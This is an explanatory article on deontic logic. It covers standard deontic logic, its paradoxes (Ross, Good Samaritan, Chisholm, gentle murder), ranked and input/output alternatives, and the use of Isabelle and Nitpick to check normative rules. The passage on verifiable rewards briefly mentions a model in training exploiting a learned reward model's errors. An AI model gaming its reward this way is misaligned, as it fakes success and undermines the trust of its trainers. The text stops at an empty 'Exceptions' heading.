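# Deontic logic and theorem provers for checking normative reasoning

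## What is deontic logic, and what can a theorem prover check?

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, "that which is binding". It studies which conclusions follow from statements about what people must, may and must not do. For example, if you must return a friend's car by noon, it follows that failing to return it by noon is impermissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Islamic thinkers were comparing obligation with necessity by the tenth century, and European thinkers were doing so before the fourteenth. Ernst Mally published a first attempt at a symbolic version in 1926, and the subject took its present shape from a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright.

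Some researchers run deontic logics inside theorem provers, programs that find or check formal proofs. People built these programs mainly for mathematics and for verifying hardware and software. Researchers can also use them to show that a moral theory contradicts itself, or that a legal conclusion depends on an unstated premise.

### Obligation, permission, prohibition

In deontic logic, O A means "it is obligatory that A", where A is any sentence that can be true or false, such as "the car is back by noon". Prohibition and permission can be defined using O and negation. A is forbidden when not-A is obligatory, and permitted when not-A is not obligatory. In symbols, P A ("it is permitted that A") means ¬O¬A, where ¬ means "not". Permission in this sense is only the absence of a prohibition, so it is weaker than the permission a person gives by saying "go ahead".

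Von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1956, a reprint of the 1951 paper) started from permission instead. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, as with theft, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden, as with obeying the law. In a smoking compartment one may smoke or refrain, so smoking there is "indifferent", or optional in the current vocabulary. In a non-smoking compartment refraining is still permitted but smoking is not. So if something is permitted, its opposite may or may not be. Von Wright applied these terms to kinds of act, such as theft. Later logicians applied them to whole sentences, which let them use the methods of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility.

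### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic borrows the idea of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. From the standpoint of any given world, the acceptable worlds are those in which everything obligatory in the given world holds. The model must meet one condition, called seriality, which is that every world has at least one world acceptable to it. The deontic operators can then be defined by counting acceptable worlds. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all of them, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none.

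| Status of A | Definition | In the acceptable worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O A | A holds in all |
| Permitted | ¬O¬A | A holds in at least one |
| Forbidden | O¬A | A holds in none |
| Optional | neither O A nor O¬A | A holds in some and fails in others |

Standard deontic logic (SDL), also called KD, is the simplest logic that fits this picture. It adds two axioms and a rule to propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if".

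- **K:** O(A → B) → (O A → O B). Read aloud: if it is obligatory that B holds whenever A does, then, if A is obligatory, B is obligatory too.
- **D:** O A → ¬O¬A. Read aloud: if A is obligatory, its opposite is not. Put differently, whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- **Necessitation:** from a proof of A, infer O A. Read aloud: every truth of logic is obligatory.

A formula is valid when it is true at every world in every model of this kind. K is valid because if A and "if A then B" both hold in every acceptable world, B must hold in every acceptable world too. D depends on seriality. Suppose O A is true. Then A holds in every acceptable world, and seriality guarantees that there is at least one. If O¬A were also true, A and ¬A would both hold in that world, which is impossible. Without seriality, there might be no acceptable world, and then everything would be trivially obligatory, including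 contradictions.

Necessitation makes every theorem obligatory, even a trivial one such as "the shop is open or it is not". It does not apply to ordinary facts, so the fact that a shop is open does not make it obligatory that it is open. Von Wright rejected the rule, holding that a tautologous act is not necessarily obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as generally a convenience that keeps SDL inside a well-studied family of modal logics, and calls K, D and necessitation all contestable. SDL deliberately has no principle that derives A from O A, since people break their obligations.

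SDL gives wrong answers in some everyday cases, especially when breaching one duty creates another. It is still the right system for showing what a machine can do with norms, because every step is short enough to follow by hand.

### Four checks on one set of rules

Suppose a shop posts four rules for closing time.

1. The shutter must be down.
2. It must be that, if the shutter is down, the alarm is on.
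3. The heating may stay on.
4. The skylight may stay open.

**Does a conclusion follow?** The claim that the alarm must be on follows from rules 1 and 2, although no rule on the list states it. Applying K to rule 2 gives "if the shutter must be down, the alarm must be on", and rule 1 requires the shutter to be down. A conclusion follows from the rules if it holds in every model in which they hold, whatever else is true of the shop. A proof establishes this for all of those models at once.

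**Are the rules consistent?** A set of sentences is consistent if some model makes all of them true. The rules are all true in a model with two worlds that are acceptable from the standpoint of tonight. In both, the shutter is down and the alarm is on. In the first, the heating is on and the skylight is closed; in the second, the heating is off and the skylight is open. Each of these worlds is acceptable from its own standpoint, which satisfies seriality. Rules 1 and 2 hold because the shutter is down and the alarm is on in both worlds, rule 3 holds because of the first world, and rule 4 holds because of the second.

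Now the manager adds a fifth rule: the alarm must be off, because cleaners come at night. The set becomes inconsistent, because rules 1 and 2 together require the alarm to be on, rule 5 requires it to be off, and D does not allow both to be obligatory. Any two of these three rules are consistent, so someone comparing rules in pairs would miss the conflict.

Whether the prover finds a contradiction also depends on the logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) points out that "A is obligatory" and "not-A is obligatory" are consistent together in a deontic logic that allows conflicts of duty, which SDL does not. A person who thinks real dilemmas exist will therefore see the contradiction as a fault in SDL, while the shop manager will probably see it as a fault in the sign.

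**Is each rule independent of the others?** A rule is independent if it does not follow from the others, and again one model is enough to show this. Take a model with a single acceptable world, where the shutter is down, the alarm is off, the heating is on and the skylight is open. Rules 1, 3 and 4 hold and rule 2 fails, so rule 2 is independent. Now suppose, leaving the cleaners aside, that the manager had also posted "the alarm must be on". This rule would be redundant, since it follows from rules 1 and 2. It would also make rule 2 redundant, because if the alarm is on in every acceptable world, it is on in every acceptable world where the shutter is down. The manager could then remove either rule without losing anything, but not both.

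**Does a proposed inference have a counterexample?** A counterexample is a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose an employee reasons that the heating may stay on and the skylight may stay open, so the heating may stay on with the skylight open. The two-world model from the consistency check is a counterexample, because both permissions hold in it but no acceptable world has the heating on and the skylight open together. Von Wright made the same point with promises. I may be free to promise a gift and free not to give it, but still forbidden to promise it and then not give it. The model doesn't show that the shop forbids heating with the skylight open, because other models of the same four rules contain an acceptable world with both. The rules leave the matter open, so a manager who wants to forbid the combination has to add another rule.

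### Provers and model finders

Each of the four checks depends on whether a certain kind of model exists. Finding such a model shows that rules are consistent, that a rule is independent, or that an inference fails. Showing that a conclusion follows, or that rules contradict each other, requires a proof that no such model exists, because a finite set of examples cannot establish that in general. Theorem provers look for proofs, and model finders look for situations that make given sentences true.

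Benzmüller and colleagues divide the practical tasks between model finders and provers. Model finders work well for confirming that a regulation is consistent and for explaining why an expected obligation does not follow from it. A prover is generally needed to trace an inconsistency to a minimal set of conflicting norms or to confirm that an obligation does follow. They recommend having both, and their own work uses Isabelle/HOL, a prover based on higher-order logic (which can quantify over properties as well as individuals), and Nitpick, a model finder that comes with it.

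Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow explain in *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL* that when a conjecture is false, most automatic proof tools search and find nothing. A user can lose hours or days on an impossible proof. People also tend to trust their own conjectures and forget to look for counterexamples, so Isabelle can search for both proofs and counterexamples in the background on every new claim.

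Nitpick looks for a counterexample by trying models with one object of a given kind, then two, and so on, by default up to ten. In one example from the user's guide, *Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025), the formula holds for domains of one and two objects but fails at three, and Nitpick reports the failure in under a second. To test whether axioms are consistent, the user asks Nitpick to refute the sentence "False". Since "False" is false in every model, any model of the axioms refutes it.

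If Nitpick finds a genuine model, the axioms are consistent, and a person can inspect the model to see why. If it finds none, Blanchette takes this only as a sign that the axioms might be unsatisfiable, because the smallest model could be infinite or larger than the search allowed. For infinite domains such as the whole numbers, Nitpick uses finite approximations, and it labels some of its counterexamples "potentially spurious". This difficulty does not arise for rules as simple as the shop's, because propositional SDL is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always ends with the right answer. In richer logics, both tools can run out of time on the same question and leave it unanswered.

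Benzmüller and colleagues encoded in SDL a handful of statements about personal data, partly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, including the fact that someone had processed data unlawfully. Nitpick found no model, which left open whether the statements were consistent. A prover then derived a contradiction from them within a few milliseconds. The researchers next tried to derive an obligation to kill a person named Mary, and the prover derived that too, because everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. They attributed the contradiction to SDL rather than the norms and switched to a different logic.

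Each step of the proof about Mary was correct, but its conclusion is conditional on the premises, as in any checked proof. In Isabelle, only a small inference kernel can create theorems, as Blanchette and colleagues describe. When Isabelle sends a problem to outside provers, it normally uses their results as a hint about which facts matter, then finds the proof again with its own prover, and the kernel checks the result. A bug in an outside prover therefore does little harm. But the kernel can't check whether people chose the right premises, translated ordinary sentences into the right formulas, or picked the right logic. If the shop manager meant rule 2 to apply only when the building is empty, the prover will still certify that the alarm must be on when cleaners are inside.

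### Verifiable rewards

Checkers of this kind have since been used to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a score called the reward, and shifts towards answers that score higher. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes without human or model judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subjects where this works, including code and mathematics, with Lean or Isabelle as the checker for mathematics. Code is usually checked by running it, and a candidate program earns its reward when it passes a set of tests (*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, 2026). The alternative is a learned reward model, trained on people's preferences. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the main reason to avoid this where possible is that a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors the model in training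 can exploit, whereas a reward from running tests depends only on whether the code passes. Passing the tests is necessary for a correct program but not sufficient, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses, while a formal proof of correctness covers every input.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with the AI model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community certified it the next day. The checks included whether the formal statement matches the informal one, which Lean cannot settle by itself, but they did not explain the proof. So a machine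 can certify reasoning that no person has yet followed, and the same kind of verdict can serve as a reward in training. Researchers have begun to use this method outside mathematics. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applies it to logical arguments in ordinary language, accepting a step only if a solver confirms that it follows and a second check confirms that the model applied the rule of inference correctly. Such rewards require tasks that can be verified, and *What Broke & Why* puts open-ended helpfulness mostly outside that class. A program can determine whether the shop's alarm must be on, given the rules on the sign, which is a question about obligation, although no program can look up whether an act is right. Is there a part of ethics that a machine can check in this way, and would a model trained on the verdicts learn anything about what people ought to do?

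## Why does the simplest logic of obligation give wrong answers?

SDL handled the shop's closing rules, but it goes wrong on some ordinary sentences. In these cases, which logicians call paradoxes, the premises look true and every step is valid in SDL, but the conclusion looks false. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, describe the paradoxes as sanity checks for deontic logics and group them by the part of SDL responsible: its rule for the consequences of an obligation, its ban on conflicting obligations, or its treatment of "if". Defenders of SDL usually reply that the translation from English is bad, or that the conclusion is true and only sounds odd.

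### What follows from an obligation

Several paradoxes use inheritance, the rule that if something is obligatory, whatever it logically implies is obligatory too. This rule follows from SDL's axioms. If A → B is a theorem, necessitation gives O(A → B), and K then gives O A → O B.

The rule requires A → B to be a theorem, not just true as things stand. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) prints the rule without that restriction. In propositional logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so under the unrestricted rule a single unkept promise would make everything obligatory.

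Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, published the best-known objection in 1941. Let p stand for "you post the letter" and b for "you burn the letter", and suppose you ought to post it (O p). Since p → (p or b) is a theorem, inheritance gives O(p or b), which means you ought to post the letter or burn it. Someone who burns the letter then fulfills an obligation and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, can claim to have done at least one thing right.

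The usual reply is that the conclusion is true but misleading, because nobody who knew that you ought to post the letter would say only that you ought to post it or burn it. I think this reply mostly succeeds.

The obligation to post the letter or burn it, O(p or b), does not permit burning it. If you cannot do both, the obligation to post it, O p, implies that burning it is forbidden. O(p or b) causes a problem only when someone counts fulfilled obligations, because a program that scored conduct by that count would give a point to a person who burned the letter.

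Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958 is harder to dismiss. Let h stand for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "thieves have robbed Smith". The sentence "Jones ought to help Smith, whom thieves have robbed" seems to become O(h and r). But "h and r" implies r, so inheritance gives O r, which says that the thieves ought to have robbed Smith. If robbery is also forbidden, this contradicts axiom D. Hilpinen and McNamara (2013), in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*, trace the pattern to medieval writers. Stephen Langton (1150–1228) observed that a man can visit his sick father only if the father is sick, but a man who wills the visit does not will the sickness.

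One reply is that the robbery is the circumstance in which the duty arises, not part of what the duty requires. The right formula is then "r and O h", from which O r does not follow. This solves Prior's example, but not a variant that Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. In the variant, a bank guard ought to know that robbers are in the bank. Nobody can know something false, so if the guard knows that robbers are there, they are there. It follows by inheritance that robbers ought to be in the bank. The translator cannot move the robbers outside the obligation, because their presence is what the guard has to know. Making the duty conditional on a robbery does not help either, since the robbery is happening and the duty applies. Some logicians conclude that the problem is inheritance itself.

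### Free choice

A host who says "you may have cake or ice cream" normally lets the guest choose. The obvious formula for this in standard deontic logic (SDL) is P(c or i), which is true if some acceptable world contains cake, even if none contains ice cream. The formula therefore does not imply that the guest may have ice cream.

Suppose a logician adds the missing principle: if "A or B" is permitted, then A is permitted and B is permitted.

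1. Assume P A.
2. Then P(A or B), by inheritance, because if "A or B" were forbidden, A would be forbidden too.
3. Then P B, by the new principle.

Since B can be any sentence, if one thing is permitted, everything is. Nothing can then be obligatory, because an obligation to do A excludes permission not to do it. But necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, so SDL with the new principle is inconsistent.

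Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen suggested in 1971 that this may not be a problem for SDL. On their reading, the host is granting two permissions, so the correct formula is "P c and P i". That works, but the translator has to know when to write "and" for a spoken "or", because a guest who reports "I may have cake or ice cream, but I forget which" does mean the weaker formula. Von Wright suggested in 1968 that there is a second, stronger kind of permission. If so, SDL leaves it out, because its operator expresses only the absence of a prohibition.

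### Conflicting obligations

Suppose a man promises Mary that he will meet her, and promises another friend that he will not. If both promises bind him, he ought to meet her (O m) and ought not to meet her (O¬m). By axiom D, O m implies ¬O¬m, which contradicts the second obligation, so in SDL it is logically impossible for both promises to bind him. Yet the conflict doesn't require an inconsistent moral code, since both obligations come from the single principle that people ought to keep their promises.

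The prover derived the obligation to kill Mary through explosion, the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the premises include both X and not-X, and let Z be any sentence. X implies "X or Z", and "X or Z" together with not-X implies Z. Both steps are ordinary, valid inferences.

Giving up axiom D makes the premises consistent, but they still make everything obligatory. Since ¬m → (m → q) is a theorem for any q, O¬m implies O(m → q) by inheritance. Together with O m, this implies O q by K.

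Defenders of SDL often reply that O stands for what a person ought to do all things considered. W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher, distinguished such duties from prima facie duties, which other duties can override. A parent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and whose child starts choking, has two prima facie duties but only one duty all things considered. The reply works in that case if someone weighs the duties before encoding them, because SDL cannot record which is weightier. It is less helpful for the man with two equally serious promises, because saying that he ought to keep one or the other is empty when he will keep one whatever he does.

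### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that did more damage to SDL than any of these cases.

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that Jones announces his visit if he makes one.
3. If Jones stays at home, he ought not to announce a visit.
4. Jones stays at home.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies because another duty has been violated. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. An adequate translation has to preserve both features.

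Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". Keeping "ought" where it stands in the English gives O g, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. The derivation continues:

5. O g → O t, from 2 by K.
6. O t, from 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from 6 by D.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, and by explosion everything follows. Someone might object that sentences 2 and 3 have the same form in ordinary thought, and that the translation should treat them alike. There are four ways to place the two "oughts":

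| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The set is inconsistent |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from 1 |
| g → O t | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from 4 |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 |

O(¬g → ¬t) is redundant because it follows from O g by inheritance, given that g → (¬g → ¬t) is a theorem. The same reasoning derives O(¬g → t), which would mean that if Jones stays at home he ought to say he is coming. Since O g implies both formulas, O(¬g → ¬t) cannot be what sentence 3 means.

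The formula g → O t is redundant for a simpler reason. Jones does not go, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows it. The third version has another defect, because sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t, which together with O g yields an obligation to go without telling the neighbours. Sentence 2 was meant to exclude this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a parallel case, called the pragmatic oddity, in which a person ought to keep a promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

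Blaming the formalization therefore fails here, because SDL offers no better one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no independent reason to think that Chisholm's sentences really are inconsistent or redundant. The problem comes from how SDL defines obligation. O A describes only the acceptable worlds, and Jones goes in all of them. Sentence 3 is about what he should do in worlds where he has already failed to go, and SDL does not rank those worlds as better or worse. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) remarks that the result is paradoxical only for someone who takes SDL to be correct, and suggests calling it "Chisholm's problem" instead. Loewer and Belzer's *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* reports that many logicians have taken the result to show that deontic logic needs a separate operator for conditional obligation.

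### Gentle murder

James Forrester's 1984 paradox needs only one conditional. Suppose that Smith ought not to kill Jones, that if he does kill Jones, he ought to kill him gently, and that he does kill him. Let k stand for "Smith kills Jones" and s for "Smith kills Jones gently".

1. O¬k, k → O s, and k are the premises.
2. O s follows from the second and third premises.
3. s → k is true by the meaning of the words, so inheritance gives O k.
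4. O k and O¬k contradict each other by D.

Moving the obligation to the front, as O(k → s), avoids the contradiction but makes the second premise redundant, because it already follows from O¬k. So does an obligation to kill brutally if Smith kills at all. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed in 1985 that the obligation covers only the manner of the killing, so the premise means that there is a killing and it ought to be gentle. This blocks step 3 because the killing itself is no longer required. But propositional SDL cannot separate an act from its manner, so the reply defends inheritance by moving to a richer language. Lou Goble rejected this solution in 1991 and blamed inheritance.

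SDL's inability to represent time has also been suggested as the cause of these puzzles, but it can explain only some of them. It is a plausible explanation for Jones, who perhaps ought to announce his visit while he can still make it, and ought not to once it is too late. Other contrary-to-duty rules involve no change over time. Hatschka and colleagues discuss a holiday cottage that must have no fence, but where any fence must be white. When there is a fence, both rules apply at the same moment. Because a white fence is a fence, a duty to have a fence follows in SDL by the same steps as in Forrester's case.

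### Rules for after a breach

*Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) attributes some of the puzzles to ambiguities in ordinary language, but treats SDL's handling of contrary-to-duty obligations as a more important flaw. Rulebooks contain many such obligations. A contract states what a seller owes after delivering the wrong item, a library charges a fine for a late book, and a nuclear plant has procedures for when the crew has failed to do something required. Hilpinen and McNamara point out that these rules often limit the harm when something has gone wrong.

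A consistency check on the rules alone can miss the problem. Chisholm's first three sentences are consistent in SDL, because they are all true in a model where Jones goes. But they also imply that he goes, because sentences 1 and 2 give O t, D then gives ¬O¬t, and sentence 3 rules out his staying at home. Rules about what Jones ought to do have therefore proved a fact about what he does. A drafter who tested only the rules would find no contradiction until someone entered the first breach.

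Rewriting the rule as an exception avoids the contradiction but changes the rule's meaning. "There may be a fence if it is white" permits a white fence, whereas the original rule treats even a white fence as a violation. Similarly, if a library fine is written as an exception, a borrower may keep the book by paying the fine.

Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, found Chisholm's pattern in data protection. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it does, it must keep the data. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them. In this example, the company has processed the data unlawfully. In SDL, the provers derived a duty to erase the data, a duty not to erase them, and a duty to kill like the one about Mary. Benzmüller and Parent then replaced SDL with a dyadic deontic logic, whose basic form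 is "given B, A is obligatory", without changing the statements. Nitpick now found a model, and the provers still derived the duty to erase, but the other two duties no longer followed.

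## Which logics of obligation have been proposed instead, and what does each give up?

SDL sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it cannot compare two worlds in which Jones has already failed to go. Some proposed replacements rank worlds more finely, and others stop treating rules as statements that can be true or false. Most handle Chisholm's sentences better than SDL does, but each gives up something that people ordinarily rely on.

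### Ranking the worlds

In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed a logic in which obligation depends on a ranking of worlds from better to worse. The basic formula, O(A/B), is read "given B, A is obligatory". It is true if A holds in all the best of the worlds where B holds. The formula for an unconditional obligation, O A, is short for O(A/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it is true if A holds in all the best worlds overall.

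Chisholm's sentences involve four kinds of world, which we can rank like this:

| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| Best | Goes and tells the neighbours |
| Second | Stays at home and does not tell them |
| Last (tied) | Goes without telling them |
| Last (tied) | Stays at home but tells them he is coming |

All four sentences are true in this model:

- **He ought to go, O(g/⊤).** In the best world overall, he goes.
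- **If he goes, he ought to tell them, O(t/g).** Of the two worlds where he goes, the one where he tells them ranks higher.
- **If he does not go, he ought not to tell them, O(¬t/¬g).** Of the two worlds where he stays, the silent one ranks higher.
- **He does not go, ¬g.** This is true if the actual world is one where he stays.

The sentences are therefore consistent. They are also independent, because a small change to the model can make any one of them false while the others remain true. Moving "stays and does not tell" to the top removes the obligation to go. Swapping the two worlds where he goes removes the obligation to tell, and swapping the two where he stays removes the obligation not to tell. The fourth sentence is false if he goes.

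In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) solve a version of the puzzle with a different ranking. In Jones's case, their order would rank going unannounced second, above both ways of staying at home. Chisholm's sentences are also true in that model, so they do not determine which ranking is right.

A ranking can have as many levels as the rules require. For Smith, Forrester's murderer, worlds without a killing rank highest, then worlds with a gentle killing, then worlds with a brutal one. This ranking implies that Smith ought not to kill Jones and that if he does, he ought to kill him gently, but it does not imply an unconditional duty to kill. However, O(A/A) is always true, so "given that Smith kills Jones, he ought to kill him" is a theorem. This is harmless only if the condition is read as something already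 fixed. Ross's paradox also remains, because if the letter is posted in all the best worlds, it is posted or burned in all of them.

This logic has to give up the step from O(A/B) to O(A/B and C), because otherwise "Jones ought to go" would imply "given that he does not go, he ought to go". But people use that step constantly. For example, a rule about tenants normally covers tenants who own a piano, but in this logic that conclusion needs a further assumption.

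Lennart Åqvist's systems E, F and G add such assumptions by degrees. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, set out what each one requires:

- **E** puts no conditions on the ranking.
- **F** adds an axiom against conflicts: if B is possible, then A and not-A cannot both be obligatory given B. In the models, this means that every possible condition has at least one best world.
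- **G** adds that doing something permitted leaves other obligations in place. If A is obligatory given B, and C is permitted given B, then A is obligatory given B and C.

In G, the rule about tenants therefore covers tenants with pianos, provided that tenants may own pianos.

David Lewis rejected the assumption that there is always a best world. For example, if giving a little more help would always be better, no world is best. In E, everything is then obligatory, because something is obligatory if it holds in every best world, and there are no best worlds.

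"Best" can mean maximal or optimal. A world is maximal if no other world is strictly better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other. The definitions differ when some worlds are not comparable. For example, the man with conflicting promises about meeting Mary might face two outcomes, neither at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, so he has no duty either way under that definition. But neither is optimal, so under the other definition everything is obligatory for him. Parent and Benzmüller report that E's axioms are sound and complete for both definitions, so a prover working only from those axioms gives the same results whichever one the user intended.

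### Two ways to detach an obligation

People who consult rules usually want to know what they ought to do now, not what they ought to do given something else. Deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one is called detachment, and there are two forms of it:

- **Factual detachment:** from B and O(A/B), infer O A.
- **Deontic detachment:** from O B and O(A/B), infer O A.

Jones is not going, and he ought not to phone if he doesn't go, so by factual detachment he ought not to phone. But he ought to go, and ought to phone if he goes, so by deontic detachment he ought to phone. A logic that allows both kinds of detachment without restriction therefore implies that he ought to phone and ought not to phone.

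The ranked model supports deontic detachment. Jones goes in the best worlds overall, and he tells in the best worlds where he goes, so he ought to tell. Factual detachment fails because Jones staying at home does not change which worlds are best.

Supporters of factual detachment object that advice for an ideal world is no guide to action in this one. They usually read O(A/B) as "if B, then O A", with a stronger "if" than the one in propositional logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* uses the gentle murder case as a counterexample. If Doe is going to kill his mother, factual detachment gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still avoid killing her. It is hard to believe that intending a terrible act creates a duty to do a slightly less terrible one.

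Many supporters of deontic detachment accept a restricted form of factual detachment, which applies only when B is settled, that is, when nobody can now change it. Under this rule, Doe has no duty to kill gently while he can still refrain from killing. The restriction helps less with Jones, who would normally phone before setting out. He can still go at that point, so the rule does not yet imply that he should stay silent.

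Deontic detachment has its own counterexample, which Pigozzi and van der Torre take from David Makinson, who credits Sven Ove Hansson. John owes Peter $1,000 and ought to pay him. If John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt. By deontic detachment, Peter ought to give the receipt before John has paid anything. The same inference looks right for an author preparing a manuscript when one rule sets the size of the main text and another makes the size of the references depend on it. Makinson's explanation is that the author is responsible for both steps, while Peter is not responsible for John's payment. On that view, a program cannot apply deontic detachment safely without information about whose duty each rule describes.

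Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre have proposed a compromise. They derive the combined duty to go and tell from Chisholm's sentences, and also the duty not to tell, but not a separate duty to tell. This requires giving up inheritance, the principle by which a duty to do two things implies a duty to do each of them.

### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones keep both answers to Jones's question by using two operators. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) give the full definition in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*. Each world has a set of actual versions, which can be read as what is still open, and a larger set of potential versions, which can be read as what could have been. A function, *ob*, lists what is obligatory in each set of worlds, or context. Something is an actual obligation if *ob* lists it for the actual versions, and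 an ideal obligation (their term is "primary") if *ob* lists it for the potential versions. In both cases it must also be possible to violate the obligation, so no tautology is obligatory.

Suppose that Jones's staying at home is fixed, but he could still phone. The actual versions of his world are the two where he stays, and the potential versions are all four. His ideal obligation is to go and tell, and his actual obligation is not to tell. These do not conflict because they belong to different operators. The drawback is that someone must state which facts are fixed, and this is often the disputed part of a case.

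Benzmüller and colleagues call this logic immune to Chisholm's paradox. In their later article on designing normative theories, Benzmüller and colleagues mention that Kjos-Hanssen has pointed out a limitation of it. The published conditions on *ob* do cause serious trouble, as a short derivation shows. It uses three of them:

- Only the part of an obligation that lies inside the context matters.
- An obligation carries over to a narrower context if it can still be met there.
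- If A is obligatory in a narrow context, then in a wider one it is obligatory that either A holds or the narrow context does not apply.

Start from the single premise that Jones ought to go.

1. Narrow the context to two worlds, "goes and tells" and "stays and does not tell". Jones can still go, so he still ought to, and here that means going and telling.
2. Widen the context to all four worlds again. By the third condition, Jones ought to avoid "stays and does not tell", since every other world either satisfies the duty or lies outside the narrow context.
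3. Narrow the context to the two worlds where he stays. He can still meet the obligation from step 2, but only by telling.

So, given that Jones stays at home, he ought to tell the neighbours he is coming. This conclusion follows from Chisholm's first sentence alone and contradicts the sense of his third. The same steps make obligatory anything that is still possible after a breach. The derivation requires a world in which Jones stays and tells, so a model finder can produce a model without such a world and report that the conclusion does not follow. The problem appears only when the premises guarantee that both options are open.

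### Rules that are neither true nor false

All the logics so far treat "Jones ought to go" as true or false. In 1938 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen saw a difficulty in this, now called Jørgensen's dilemma. An inference is valid if true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Commands such as "leave the room" are neither true nor false, so it seems nothing can follow from them. Yet if a certain book is on the table, the command "take all the books off the table" seems to require taking that book off.

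One reply distinguishes norms from statements about norms. An official who says "you may park here for an hour" can create a permission, while a passer-by who says the same words reports one, and the report can be true or false. Deontic logic could then be a logic of such reports, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would not explain how a set of norms comes to require one thing and not another.

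Input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre (2000), in *Input/Output Logics*, introduced, is an attempt to fill that gap. A norm is a pair (a, x), read "in situation a, x is required". The pair is not a formula, so nobody can negate it or ask whether it is true. The facts go in, the norms turn them into requirements, and ordinary logic works only at the two ends. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, call logic the "secretarial assistant" of the norms. The simplest version has three steps:

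1. Take the facts and add everything that follows from them.
2. For each norm whose condition is now among the facts, collect its requirement.
3. Add everything that follows from the collected requirements.

In symbols, out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where A is the set of facts, G is the set of norms, and Cn adds all logical consequences. Facts do not automatically become requirements, so the odd theorem O(A/A) no longer holds.

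This version cannot reason by cases. Suppose one norm requires closing the window if it rains, and another requires closing it if it snows. If we know only that it is raining or snowing, neither condition is among the facts, so nothing is required. A second version adds reasoning by cases. A third lets requirements count as inputs for further norms, which is deontic detachment, and a fourth does both.

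Jones's norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), and the fact is ¬g. The simplest version requires him to go and not to tell, although it is already a fact that he does not go. If requirements can serve as inputs, it requires him both to tell and not to tell. Makinson and van der Torre remove just enough norms for the output to be consistent with the facts. Here that means removing the norm that he must go. The other two stay, and the output is that he must not tell.

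The remedy depends on how the rules are worded. In one of Makinson and van der Torre's examples, one rule bans fences and dogs at a cottage, and a second requires a fence and a warning sign wherever there is a dog. Suppose the cottage has a dog. If the first rule is a single norm, the method removes it, and the cottage must have a fence and a sign. If the drafter splits that rule into "no fence" and "no dog", the method must remove "no dog", but it can then restore consistency equally well by removing either "no fence" or the rule about dogs. Only the first choice requires a fence and a sign, so if the user accepts only what both choices require, the cottage needs neither. Makinson and van der Torre ask whether this sensitivity is a virtue or a vice. It is a practical hazard for anyone encoding legislation, since drafters split and merge clauses for reasons of style.

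Because obligations exist only as outputs, it is also unclear how to express "it is permitted that it is obligatory that A" or combine the system with logics of knowledge and action. Automation is less of an obstacle, since Steen (2020) presents procedures that decide whether something is obligatory given a set of norms and a situation.

### Exceptions

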